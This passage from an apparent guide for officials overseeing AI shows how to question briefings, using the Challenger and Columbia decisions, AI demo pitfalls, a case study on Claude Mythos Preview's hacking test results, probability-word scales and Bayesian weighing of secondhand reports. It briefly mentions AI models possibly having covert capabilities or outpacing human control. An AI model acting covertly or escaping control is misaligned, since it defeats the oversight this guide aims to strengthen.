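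A briefer should be able to explain where such a figure comes from. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials instead wrote that, because the shuttle carried people, the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

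Officials had also used a technical term to reassure one another. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only after engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers never meant the beam to crack, so they can't claim a safety margin.

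NASA had flown 113 shuttle missions, including Columbia's last, and two had ended with the shuttle destroyed. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 113 flights would have been about 31%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

### Columbia: the last line of the slide

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent the next week working out whether the shuttle could return safely. They used a computer model called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will go into the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers judged that the real damage would be less severe, partly because the model tended to overestimate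 depth.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reprinted a slide that the engineers used to explain this, along with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The slide arranged 11 short sentences in six levels of headings and bullet points.

| Place on the slide | What the engineers wrote |
|---|---|
| Title | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" |
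| Upper part | Crater had predicted deeper damage than the tests produced |
| Middle | Foam could get through the tile coating if it was heavy and fast enough, and could then do significant damage |
| Last line | The foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests |

The debris was thus 640 times the size of the pieces used to calibrate the model. The board later put the figure at 400, which is still far outside the range of the tests. The slide's title would lead a manager to think the tests were reassuring, but its last line showed that they were almost irrelevant to this piece of foam. Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The slide was also about tiles, but the board eventually traced the disaster to a hole in the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing.

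The full briefing took 40 minutes. A manager named Don McCormack then cut it to about three minutes for the team running the mission, which Linda Ham chaired. McCormack told her there might be significant tile damage but no danger to the flight. Ham asked what he meant, and he began to describe how large the damaged area could be. She asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", meaning a repair to make after landing. He said, "Right." The meeting's official minutes did not mention the foam.

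Two days later, an engineer named Rodney Rocha wrote to his managers that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was finished, when an important part was still under way. When the analysis was finished, it also found no danger. The engineers had wanted photographs of the wing, but managers refused to request them unless the engineers could show the photographs were mandatory. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven people on board.

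### Were the slides to blame?

Tufte (2003) argued in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website, that PowerPoint was "inherently defective" for serious technical work. Several readers disagreed. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, replied that drawing comfort from tests on tiny pieces of foam would be just as illogical if the tests appeared in a well-formatted written report. Amos Bannister asked whether slides caused the problem or were a symptom of managers who wanted only the outcome. Tufte answered that some tools are worse than others, and that it was implausible to blame nearly everyone who used PowerPoint.

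The board criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers, but it also blamed many other problems. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule. Its safety staff relied on funding from the program they were supposed to check. Foam had hit shuttles so often without disaster that managers saw it as a maintenance problem. The board also described how information gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it rises through any hierarchy, which can happen in any format.

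Challenger supports the readers' objection. Thiokol's charts that night, some of them handwritten, ended in a plain recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Everyone on the call understood it, and managers still overrode it. Better slides might have helped the people who decided about Columbia, but those people would also have had to want to know how bad the damage could be. Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, later looked at slides for a 2006 shuttle flight and wondered whether their poor quality pointed to "deeper intellectual failures". An overseer can likewise treat a confusing slide as a reason to ask about the work behind it.

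### What a live demonstration proves

AI briefings often include a demonstration. A presenter types a request, and a few minutes later the model has built a website or broken into a test computer. If the presenter isn't cheating, this proves that the model can do that task under those conditions. But a demonstration is more vivid than a chart, so it is easy to conclude too much from it.

The presenter chose the task for the demonstration, probably because the model is good at it. A model that fails at 39 tasks out of 40 can still look impressive when the fortieth is demonstrated. An overseer can ask somebody outside the company to bring a few tasks that the presenter hasn't seen.

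The number of attempts matters just as much, especially if the demonstration is a recording. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and its developers try 20 times, they have a 64% chance of recording at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

Staff may also have done some of the work, such as spending a week writing the instructions, choosing the right software for the model to attack, or stopping it when it went the wrong way. This doesn't make a demonstration dishonest, but it means the audience is seeing what a skilled team can do with the model, and a beginner using the same model might fail.

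Demonstrations usually don't show the cost. If each attempt costs $500 and one in 20 works, a success costs $10,000 on average, plus the time of whoever works out which attempt succeeded. A government may easily afford that when a teenager can't.

Finally, the audience doesn't see what would have happened without the model. Suppose 12 of 20 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a model's help. That would be a serious finding if only two of another 20 completed it with just a search engine, but not if 11 did.

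A demonstration that goes wrong is weak evidence too. The internet connection may have failed, or the presenter may have worded the request badly.

### Ten questions, in order

The questions below apply to both warnings and reassurances. The answers are invented, and the briefer giving them has just told a minister that a new model can break into company networks.

| | Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | What the weak answer implies |
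|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What exactly can the model do, in one sentence? | "It can take over a small test network with no defenders, starting from one staff account." | "It's a game changer for hackers." | There is no claim to check yet |
| 2 | Who tested it, and can I see their report? | "The developer, in March. A government institute repeated the test. Here are both reports." | "It's common knowledge in the field." | This is an opinion until somebody finds the test |
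| 3 | How does the test differ from the real situation? | "Real networks are about ten times as large, and people defend them." | "The test was very realistic." | The gap may be as large as the one on the Columbia slide |
| 4 | How many times did it try, and how often did it succeed? | "It tried 200 times and succeeded 60 times." | "You saw it work." | You may have seen the best of many attempts |
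| 5 | What did people do to help? | "An expert spent two days on the instructions. Nobody stepped in after that." | "The AI did everything." | The briefer may not know how much of the skill was human |
| 6 | What did it cost? | "About $400 an attempt, so roughly $1,300 for each success." | "Computing gets cheaper all the time." | You can't tell who could afford to do this |
| 7 | How well would people do without it, or with the previous model? | "The previous model succeeded 10 times in 200. A professional takes about two days per network." | "Nothing like this existed before." | The improvement may be small |
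| 8 | What might make the true figure higher or lower? | "Better tools would probably raise it. Two of the networks may have been in its training data." | "We followed the standard procedure." | Nobody has looked for errors in either direction |
| 9 | Who disagrees, and what did you leave out? | "One tester thinks the networks were too easy. I cut her comments for length, but here they are." | "Everyone is on board." | People may have kept quiet, as they did on the Challenger call |
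| 10 | What result would change your mind? | "If it fails against defended networks next month, I'll withdraw the warning." | "It's only going to get better." | The belief doesn't depend on this test |

Asking the questions in order saves time, because briefers sometimes change their claim after the first question, and asking about attempts or costs is pointless until the claim is settled. Even people on the same call can disagree about what they heard. On an earlier call on the day before the Challenger launch, one NASA manager understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while another thought the company was only raising questions. The ninth question comes late because people can say more precisely what they disagree with once they have heard the details. If time is running out, it is worth skipping ahead to that question.

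One weak answer doesn't discredit a briefer, who may just be passing on what somebody else wrote. "I don't know, but I can find out by Thursday" is a good answer to any of the ten questions. An overseer should worry more about a briefer who answers everything confidently but has no documents to support the answers.

How the overseer asks also affects the answer. Ham put the reassuring answer into one of her questions, so McCormack only had to agree. "How bad could it be?" would have given him room to finish his point. A general invitation to object doesn't work well either, since it was met with silence before both accidents. The Columbia board faulted managers for not polling the people in the room or bringing in outsiders. A minister can ask each person by name, starting with the most junior, and can arrange to speak to a tester without the tester's boss present.

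Asking for numbers can also silence people. Boisjoly had no figures, but he had examined the blackened grease from the coldest flight and knew that the next launch would be far outside anything NASA had tried. The Columbia engineers needed photographs to prove that the wing was damaged, but managers wanted proof before they would request any. Boisjoly and the Columbia engineers had to prove that a flight was dangerous, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. An overseer should decide before a briefing who has to prove what, and should let specialists describe what they have seen even if they can't yet measure it.

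### The questions applied to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A hurried briefer might have told a minister that Anthropic had built a hacking machine too dangerous to release.

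The first question breaks that sentence into several claims. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program that an attacker might be able to use. Exploiting it means writing an attack that works, which can be much harder. Breaking into a company takes both, and usually requires getting past people and software that are looking for intruders. A model could get much better at one of these and barely improve at another.

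Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Evidence | What a minister could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| It is much better at exploiting flaws | Epoch AI found a real jump | The claim as it stands |
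| It is much better at finding flaws | Epoch AI found the practical gain unclear | That this is still an open question |
| It can break into well-defended companies | The AI Security Institute's test networks had no defenders | That the institute's tests did not show this |

The second question has a good answer in this case, because the AI Security Institute also tested the model, so the claim did not rest on Anthropic's word alone. The answer to the fourth is that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts on the institute's Cooling Tower network. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Saying that the model fails most of the time would be accurate but falsely comforting, because if the true rate is 30%, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

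The seventh question matters most for the disputed claim about finding flaws. Nobody can tell how much of a long list of newly discovered flaws to credit to the new model without knowing what an older model, or a good security team, would have found in the same software with the same time and money. A minister would also learn more from the number of flaws that attackers could really use than from the total.

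Anthropic's interests give reasons both to believe its warning and to doubt it. A company that limits access to its newest model gives up sales, which makes its warning more believable than an ordinary boast. But the warning also advertises the model as the most powerful available. Epoch AI's review is better evidence about the claim than guesses about Anthropic's motives, so an overseer doesn't have to decide which motive was stronger.

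Whether seven months is a big jump depends on the decision being made. On the old trend, models would have reached the same level in about November 2026. A legislator working on a law that would take two years to come into force could have carried on much as before. A hospital that had planned to replace its oldest computers that autumn had a good reason to replace them that spring instead.

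## Turn words of probability into numbers

Even a briefer with good answers to those ten questions may sum up by calling something "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". Two people can agree on such a phrase and mean quite different things by it. American intelligence officers discovered this in 1951, after trying to predict whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia.

### What "serious possibility" meant

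Their estimate concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

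In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent months only seeming to agree.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of words and odds. They began with 11 phrases but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, so they cut the list to five. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility".

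Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table, and others attacked it. He called his opponents "poets". One of them accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision", an objection that people still raise.

### The same word on four scales

Several organizations now publish a scale like Kent's. American intelligence agencies follow the scale in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). NATO has a scale for military intelligence, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research.

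| US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | No separate term | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
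| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | No separate term | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

"Highly likely" means 80% to 90% in a British assessment and more than 90% in a NATO one, even though Britain belongs to NATO. Their ranges for "highly unlikely" don't overlap either. An American analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the IPCC would call it only "unlikely".

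The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, but a reader could reasonably assume it stops where "very likely" begins. The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no obvious term for a chance of exactly 50%. It also uses "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to 50%. That sounds much like the phrase that caused Kent's trouble, and a minister who didn't know the scale might well guess it meant 10%.

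### Whether readers use the scales

Publishing a scale in an appendix does little good. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One sentence predicted that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. Some participants saw only the words. Others could click a link to the US scale, move the mouse over the words to see the range, or read the range in brackets in the sentence.

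The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 66% when the phrase came with numbers in brackets, compared with 32% for words alone. These percentages measure overlap, not the share of people who understood the phrase. People's best estimates fell inside the official range 82% of the time with brackets and 59% without.

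Wintle's study built on work by David Budescu and colleagues, who had used sentences from IPCC reports. In that earlier work, readers' interpretations were consistent with the IPCC's meaning 40% of the time on average when the sentences included numbers in brackets, and 27% of the time when readers had a link to the scale. They opened the link only about one time in eight. In Wintle's study, 47% of readers with a link clicked it at least once, usually for only a couple of the eight sentences.

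A later experiment used NATO's scale and added a group that saw numbers without words. The 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a fictional analyst's judgment about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or whether half would die. The NATO results below come from the 902 participants who first saw the scale with its numbers.

| What readers saw | US scale: average overlap | US scale: best estimate in range | NATO scale: average overlap | NATO scale: best estimate in range |
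|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Words with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 72% | 69% |
| Range only | Not tested | Not tested | 75% | 69% |

The two experiments calculated overlap differently, so figures are safer to compare within a column than across a row. Numbers helped a great deal in both. In the NATO experiment, the typical reader who saw only words took both "likely" and "unlikely" to mean about 50%. More than a third of that group answered between 49% and 51%, and some of them probably meant that they didn't know. Adding words to the numerical range didn't measurably improve understanding, but it did no harm either.

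These participants were ordinary members of the public, and a minister who reads intelligence reports every week may do better. But training doesn't solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, but whose interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes. Budescu's team also found that people's beliefs about climate change influenced how they read the IPCC's words. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped may similarly read "unlikely" as "no", though Wintle and colleagues found no such link with political views in their own study.

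Numbers also seem to be passed on more accurately than words, which matters to an overseer at the end of a long reporting chain. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) took messages from official documents on subjects such as public health and the economy. They reported in a conference poster that numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately and without bias.

### The case against numbers

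Analysts can state a probability as a range when their judgment doesn't support a single figure. If an analyst can't tell 30% from 45%, a figure such as 37% would be silly, but "30% to 45%" is no more precise than the judgment behind it. Giving a range addresses the most common objection to numbers, which is that they make a guess look like a measurement. The UK government cites this objection as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data.

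Vague words can also leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Suppose a hospital can spend $300,000 to prevent an attack that would otherwise cost it $1 million. If money is all that counts, the protection is worth buying when the chance of an attack is above 30%. An adviser says an attack is "unlikely". On all four scales, that word covers chances both above and below 30%, so the hospital still can't tell whether to buy the protection.

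*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, tested the concern that numerical probabilities make officials overconfident and more willing to take risks. In survey experiments, national security professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker forecasters. False precision is therefore a bigger concern for the person producing the number than for the person reading it, and an overseer can reasonably want the number while doubting the skill of whoever supplied it.

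#### Readers and writers who prefer words

Kent conceded that there were probably as many "poets" among readers as among writers, and that these readers would not appreciate a carefully chosen probability. Later research has mostly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. For readers who want words, a report can give the numerical range in brackets after each word of probability.

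Staff who dislike numbers may get used to them. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put figures out of ten next to its probability words. Its analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think the figures were scientific calculations. According to the unit's own account, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their judgments.

Words of probability can also carry advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. This favors words if the overseer wants to know what the adviser would do, but advice implied only by word choice is hard to question. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed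 a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", even though other participants had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

A briefer may prefer words for a worse reason, to push the listener's estimate up. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, had academic researchers report the size of an effect from a research paper to government policymakers, using either a number or a phrase such as "the effect was substantial". When the researchers earned more if the policymakers guessed accurately, 13% chose words. When they earned more if the policymakers guessed high, the share choosing words was 29 percentage points higher, and the policymakers' guesses were higher too. In a more abstract version with members of the public, the difference in the share choosing words was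 25 points.

Thaler and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to lie. Someone who knows that an event has a 57% chance may not want to write "66%", but can call the event "probable" and hope for the same effect. Ranges allow some of the same leeway, and participants with a reason to persuade were also much more likely to choose a ten-point range over a single figure. An overseer should therefore ask for a best estimate as well as a range.

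#### Blame for a wrong number

An adviser may feel safer writing "unlikely" than "10%", for fear of looking foolish if the event happens. Collins and Mandel compared how credible people found forecasters after the outcome was known.

| Forecast and outcome | More credible format |
|---|---|
| Low probability, and the event happened | Numbers |
| Low probability, and the event did not happen | Words |
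| High probability, whatever happened | No difference |

The adviser in this example would have been better off giving a number in the very case they feared. Words worked better when a low forecast turned out well, so an adviser who cares only about reputation can't be sure which format will serve them better. A number also helps the overseer, because nobody can work out an adviser's calibration from a list of "unlikely"s without first agreeing on what the word meant. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

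### Likelihood is not confidence

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads can say that the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin, and suspects it may be a trick coin, might also say 50%. But the second person has almost no evidence and could change to 90% after a few tosses.

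British intelligence assessments rate confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information available, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The analysts can also state where the remaining doubt comes from and how they might reduce it. This is often the most useful part for an overseer, who may be able to order another test.

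American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A 2019 study by the National Intelligence University, which serves the US intelligence agencies, reported that sentences containing both had confused senior readers. Even after the two were separated, agencies disagreed about what the confidence levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

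The study also pointed out that likelihood and confidence are not wholly independent. An analyst can reasonably write, with moderate confidence, that one country will probably invade another. But calling the invasion almost certain while expressing low confidence in that judgment makes little sense, because weak evidence seldom justifies near certainty. An overseer who hears a claim like that about an AI model should ask the briefer to explain it.

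### A test case: "95–100% confidence"

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient. Others soon restated this forecast as a level of confidence.

That October, a "Key Update" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* repeated the judgment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The report reviews AI research and has an advisory panel from 30 countries. Its chair and two lead writers also wrote a short article about the update, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025).

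| | NCSC | Key Update | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Almost certainly" | "Almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" | "With 95-100% confidence" |
| What AI improves | "Elements of cyber intrusion operations" | "Cyber offence" | "Cybercrime effectiveness" |
| Timing | AI will "continue" to do this | By 2027 | By 2027 |

The centre's wording expressed likelihood. Its document reproduces the British yardstick, on which "almost certain" means a chance of about 95% to just under 100%, and gives no rating of high, moderate or low confidence. The figures in the later versions are therefore right, but "confidence", as British analysts use the word, is the wrong term for them.

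Many readers would not be misled, since in everyday speech "I'm 95% confident" means "I think there's a 95% chance". But an official who knows the intelligence terms could conclude that the centre had rated its evidence as extremely strong. The Key Update at least kept "almost certainly", which would lead a careful reader back to the yardstick, but the article dropped the phrase.

The changes in scope may matter more. The claim that AI makes some parts of an intrusion more efficient is modest, especially as the centre thought this was almost certainly happening already. "Cybercrime" is also the wrong category, because the centre was writing about governments' hackers as well as criminals.

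In the same assessment, the centre called advanced attacks that are fully automated from start to finish "unlikely" by 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. A minister who heard only the word "unlikely" might have dismissed a risk that large.

### What to do with a phrase from an AI report

The NCSC named its scale, so anyone can convert its words. Most AI reports use phrases with no scale at all.

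1. Copy the exact phrase and check whether the author names a scale. If so, use that scale's range and say which scale it is. British intelligence analysts who use other wording have to explain it, under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*.
2. Decide whether the phrase is about likelihood, confidence or something else, such as timing.
3. Ask the author to name an event and a date, so that people can later tell whether the prediction came true.
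4. Ask the author for the lowest, highest and best estimate of its probability, then ask separately how good the evidence is.
5. If the author won't or can't answer, pass on the original words and add that the author gave no figure.

| Phrase | Who used it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "On the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats | OpenAI, about its models | How likely is it that a model you release in the next 12 months will do this, and what would count as help? |
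| "Highly uncertain" whether AI could outpace human control | The AI Security Institute's directors, to the prime minister | Do you mean that the chance is near 50%, or that you have little evidence for any figure? |
| "Unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | Anthropic, about its models | Is that closer to 5% or 40%, and what would count as strong? |
| "Could soon" assist users to develop biological weapons | Bengio and colleagues, about AI systems | By what date, and with what probability? |

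An author may reply that they can't honestly give a figure. Kent accepted that this happens, which is why he didn't assign odds to "possible". But even a very wide range is useful. If an author answers "anywhere from 5% to 70%", the overseer learns how little is known and can check whether the same decision would make sense at both ends, in which case a better number isn't needed.

Overseers should never supply a number on the author's behalf, even when they have a scale for converting words into numbers. Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", or about 75%, and "could" as a synonym for "possible", to which he gave no odds. In the institute's letter to the prime minister, its directors "believe" that AI "could" outpace human control. A briefer using Kent's table might tell ministers that the institute sees a 75% chance of losing control of AI, a figure its directors never gave.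 Overseers who need a number for their own planning can choose one, as long as they label it as theirs.

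## Work out how far a secondhand report should move you

Even when a briefer gives a clear probability, an overseer should allow for the chance that the briefer misread the test or that the test was wrong. A short calculation can account for both. This section uses one invented example throughout.

An overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a network defended like an ordinary company's. A government institute gives the model an attack exercise, and it passes. Of the models that have this ability, 80% pass the exercise, but so do 10% of those that lack it, perhaps because the answers were in their training data.

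### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The overseer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance.

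A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The result also depends on the starting belief, so two overseers who fully agree about the evidence can still disagree about the model. After the same test, an overseer who began at 5% should end at about 30%, and one who began at 50% should end at 89%.

### Adding a briefer

Now suppose the overseer doesn't see the result and only hears from a briefer that the model passed. Briefers make mistakes, for the reasons given earlier. This one reports a pass 95% of the time when the model passed and 15% of the time when it failed.

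It helps to imagine 1,000 claims like this one, of which 200 are true.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| The model passed | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| It passed, and the briefer reports a pass | 152 | 76 | 228 | 67% |
| It failed, but the briefer reports a pass | 6 | 108 | 114 | 5% |
| All reports of a pass | 158 | 184 | 342 | 46% |

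The overseer should therefore be 46% sure, not 67%. The briefer reports only 15% of failures as passes, but failures are so common that a third of the reported passes (114 of 342) are really failures.

The same calculation works for any test and any briefer. Let a and b be the chances of a positive test if the claim is true or false. Let h and f be the chances that the briefer reports a positive after a positive or a negative test. The likelihood ratio of the report is then:

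[ha + f(1 − a)] / [hb + f(1 − b)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.79 / 0.23, or about 3.4, compared with 8 for the test itself. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) takes the formula from a 1971 article by David Schum and Wesley DuCharme. Schum later studied how courts reason from testimony. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), he and Martin blame a good deal of confusion on people treating testimony about an event as if it were the event.

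If the briefer tells an official with the same error rates, and the official tells the overseer, the calculation repeats with 0.79 and 0.23 in place of a and b. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.3, and the overseer should be 37% sure.

### A good test can't rescue a poor briefer

The top of the formula equals f + (h − f)a, and the bottom equals f + (h − f)b. As long as h is larger than f, the ratio is greatest for a perfect test, where a is 1 and b is 0. Its maximum is therefore h/f.

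For this briefer, h/f is 0.95 / 0.15, or about 6.3. Even if the test were flawless, a report from this briefer could raise the overseer's belief to at most 61%, and a report passed through both the briefer and the official could raise it to at most 46%. Schum and Martin likewise concluded that a chain of inference in which each step depends only on the one before is no stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is.

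False alarms weaken a reported pass more than missed passes do. If the briefer never missed a pass, h would rise from 0.95 to 1, and a reported pass would justify a probability of 47% instead of 46%. Cutting f from 0.15 to 0.05 instead would raise that probability to 58%.

False alarms matter even more when a positive result is rare. Suppose the institute uses a much harder exercise that 8% of capable models and 1% of the others pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is still 8, so an overseer who saw the result would still be 67% sure that the model is capable. But nearly all models fail this exercise, so most reported passes are mistakes, and hearing about a pass from the briefer should leave the overseer only 25% sure. An overseer should be especially keen to see the original result when the reported one is spectacular.

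The formula assumes that the briefer knows nothing about the model except the test result. A report from someone who has also tested the model could be worth more than the result alone.

### When two reports agree

If a second briefer with the same error rates also reports that the model passed, how much evidence the second report adds depends on that briefer's source.

| What the second briefer did | Belief after both reports |
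|---|---|
| Repeated the first briefer's words | 46% |
| Read the same test result separately | 62% |
| Read the result of a separate test | 75% |

In the bottom row, the overseer multiplies the likelihood ratio of 3.4 by itself. In the middle row, both reports depend on one test, so the formula uses h² and f² in place of h and f, and the ratio is about 6.6. A second reader makes it less likely that somebody misread the result, but doesn't change the chance that the test was wrong. Agreement among any number of people who read that one test can't justify more than 67% confidence, whereas three separate tests, each with its own briefer, would justify 91%.

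Tests count as separate evidence only if their errors are independent. If the model saw the answers to both tests in training, passing both is little stronger evidence than passing one. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out likelihood ratios for any number of unreliable sources, including sources that contradict each other.

People are bad at noticing the difference between the rows of that table. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favorable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavorable article. A second group read the same five articles, but the favorable ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

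Readers who saw four experts cited were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than the third group, and those who saw one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference was not statistically significant, although most readers could pick out the names they had seen.

In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether articles with different sources or articles with the same source were more believable. Half chose different sources. Among that half, agreement between articles that shared a source still raised confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 for articles with different sources, and the difference was again not statistically significant.

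Readers may have had a reason for this, since four journalists who all choose the same expert may know that the expert is good. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the journalists with students, and got much the same result. Readers could still have assumed, though, that the students had picked the most persuasive source. People did much better when the claim was about something anyone could see. In a story about a bear at a school, four witnesses added 23 points, while one witness quoted in four articles added only four. Claims about what an AI model can do are more like forecasts about Japan's economy than like bear sightings, so an overseer should expect to be fooled and ask each briefer which test they relied on.

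### "At least one test was positive"

An accurate report can still mislead if somebody chose which result to pass on. Suppose the institute ran five independent tests, and a briefer who never misreads anything says that the model passed "at least one". A model with the ability would almost certainly pass at least one, but a model without it would also do so 41% of the time, because it has five chances to pass by luck. The likelihood ratio is only 2.4, and the overseer should be 38% sure that the model has the ability. An overseer who heard "it passed the test" and didn't know about the other four would be 67% sure.

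If the institute had run 20 tests, "at least one" would justify only 22%, hardly more than the overseer believed at the start.

The full count is worth far more than the phrase.

| Passes out of five | Belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 99.6% |

The top row looks extreme because a capable model should rarely fail four tests out of five. The failures may share a cause, such as poor tools in every test, in which case a single pass deserves more weight than the table gives it. But the phrase "at least one" fits every row, from near-certainty that the claim is false to near-certainty that it is true.

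### When the report is "nothing found"

If the overseer sees that the model failed the original test, the likelihood ratio is (1 − a) / (1 − b), or 0.2 / 0.9. The overseer's belief falls from 20% to about 5%.

That reassurance depends heavily on a, the chance that a capable model passes. If the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools, a might be only 0.4, and the same failure would lower belief only to 14%. Testers could say "we tested it and found nothing" in either case, so an overseer who hears this should ask how often the test catches a model that has the ability.

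How far a report should move you also depends on the briefer's habits. The briefer in this example tends to exaggerate, rarely missing a pass but often reporting one when the model failed. Another might play results down, reporting only 70% of passes but wrongly reporting a pass after just 2% of failures.

| Briefer | h | f | Belief after "it passed" | Belief after "it failed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
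| Tends to exaggerate | 0.95 | 0.15 | 46% | 6% |
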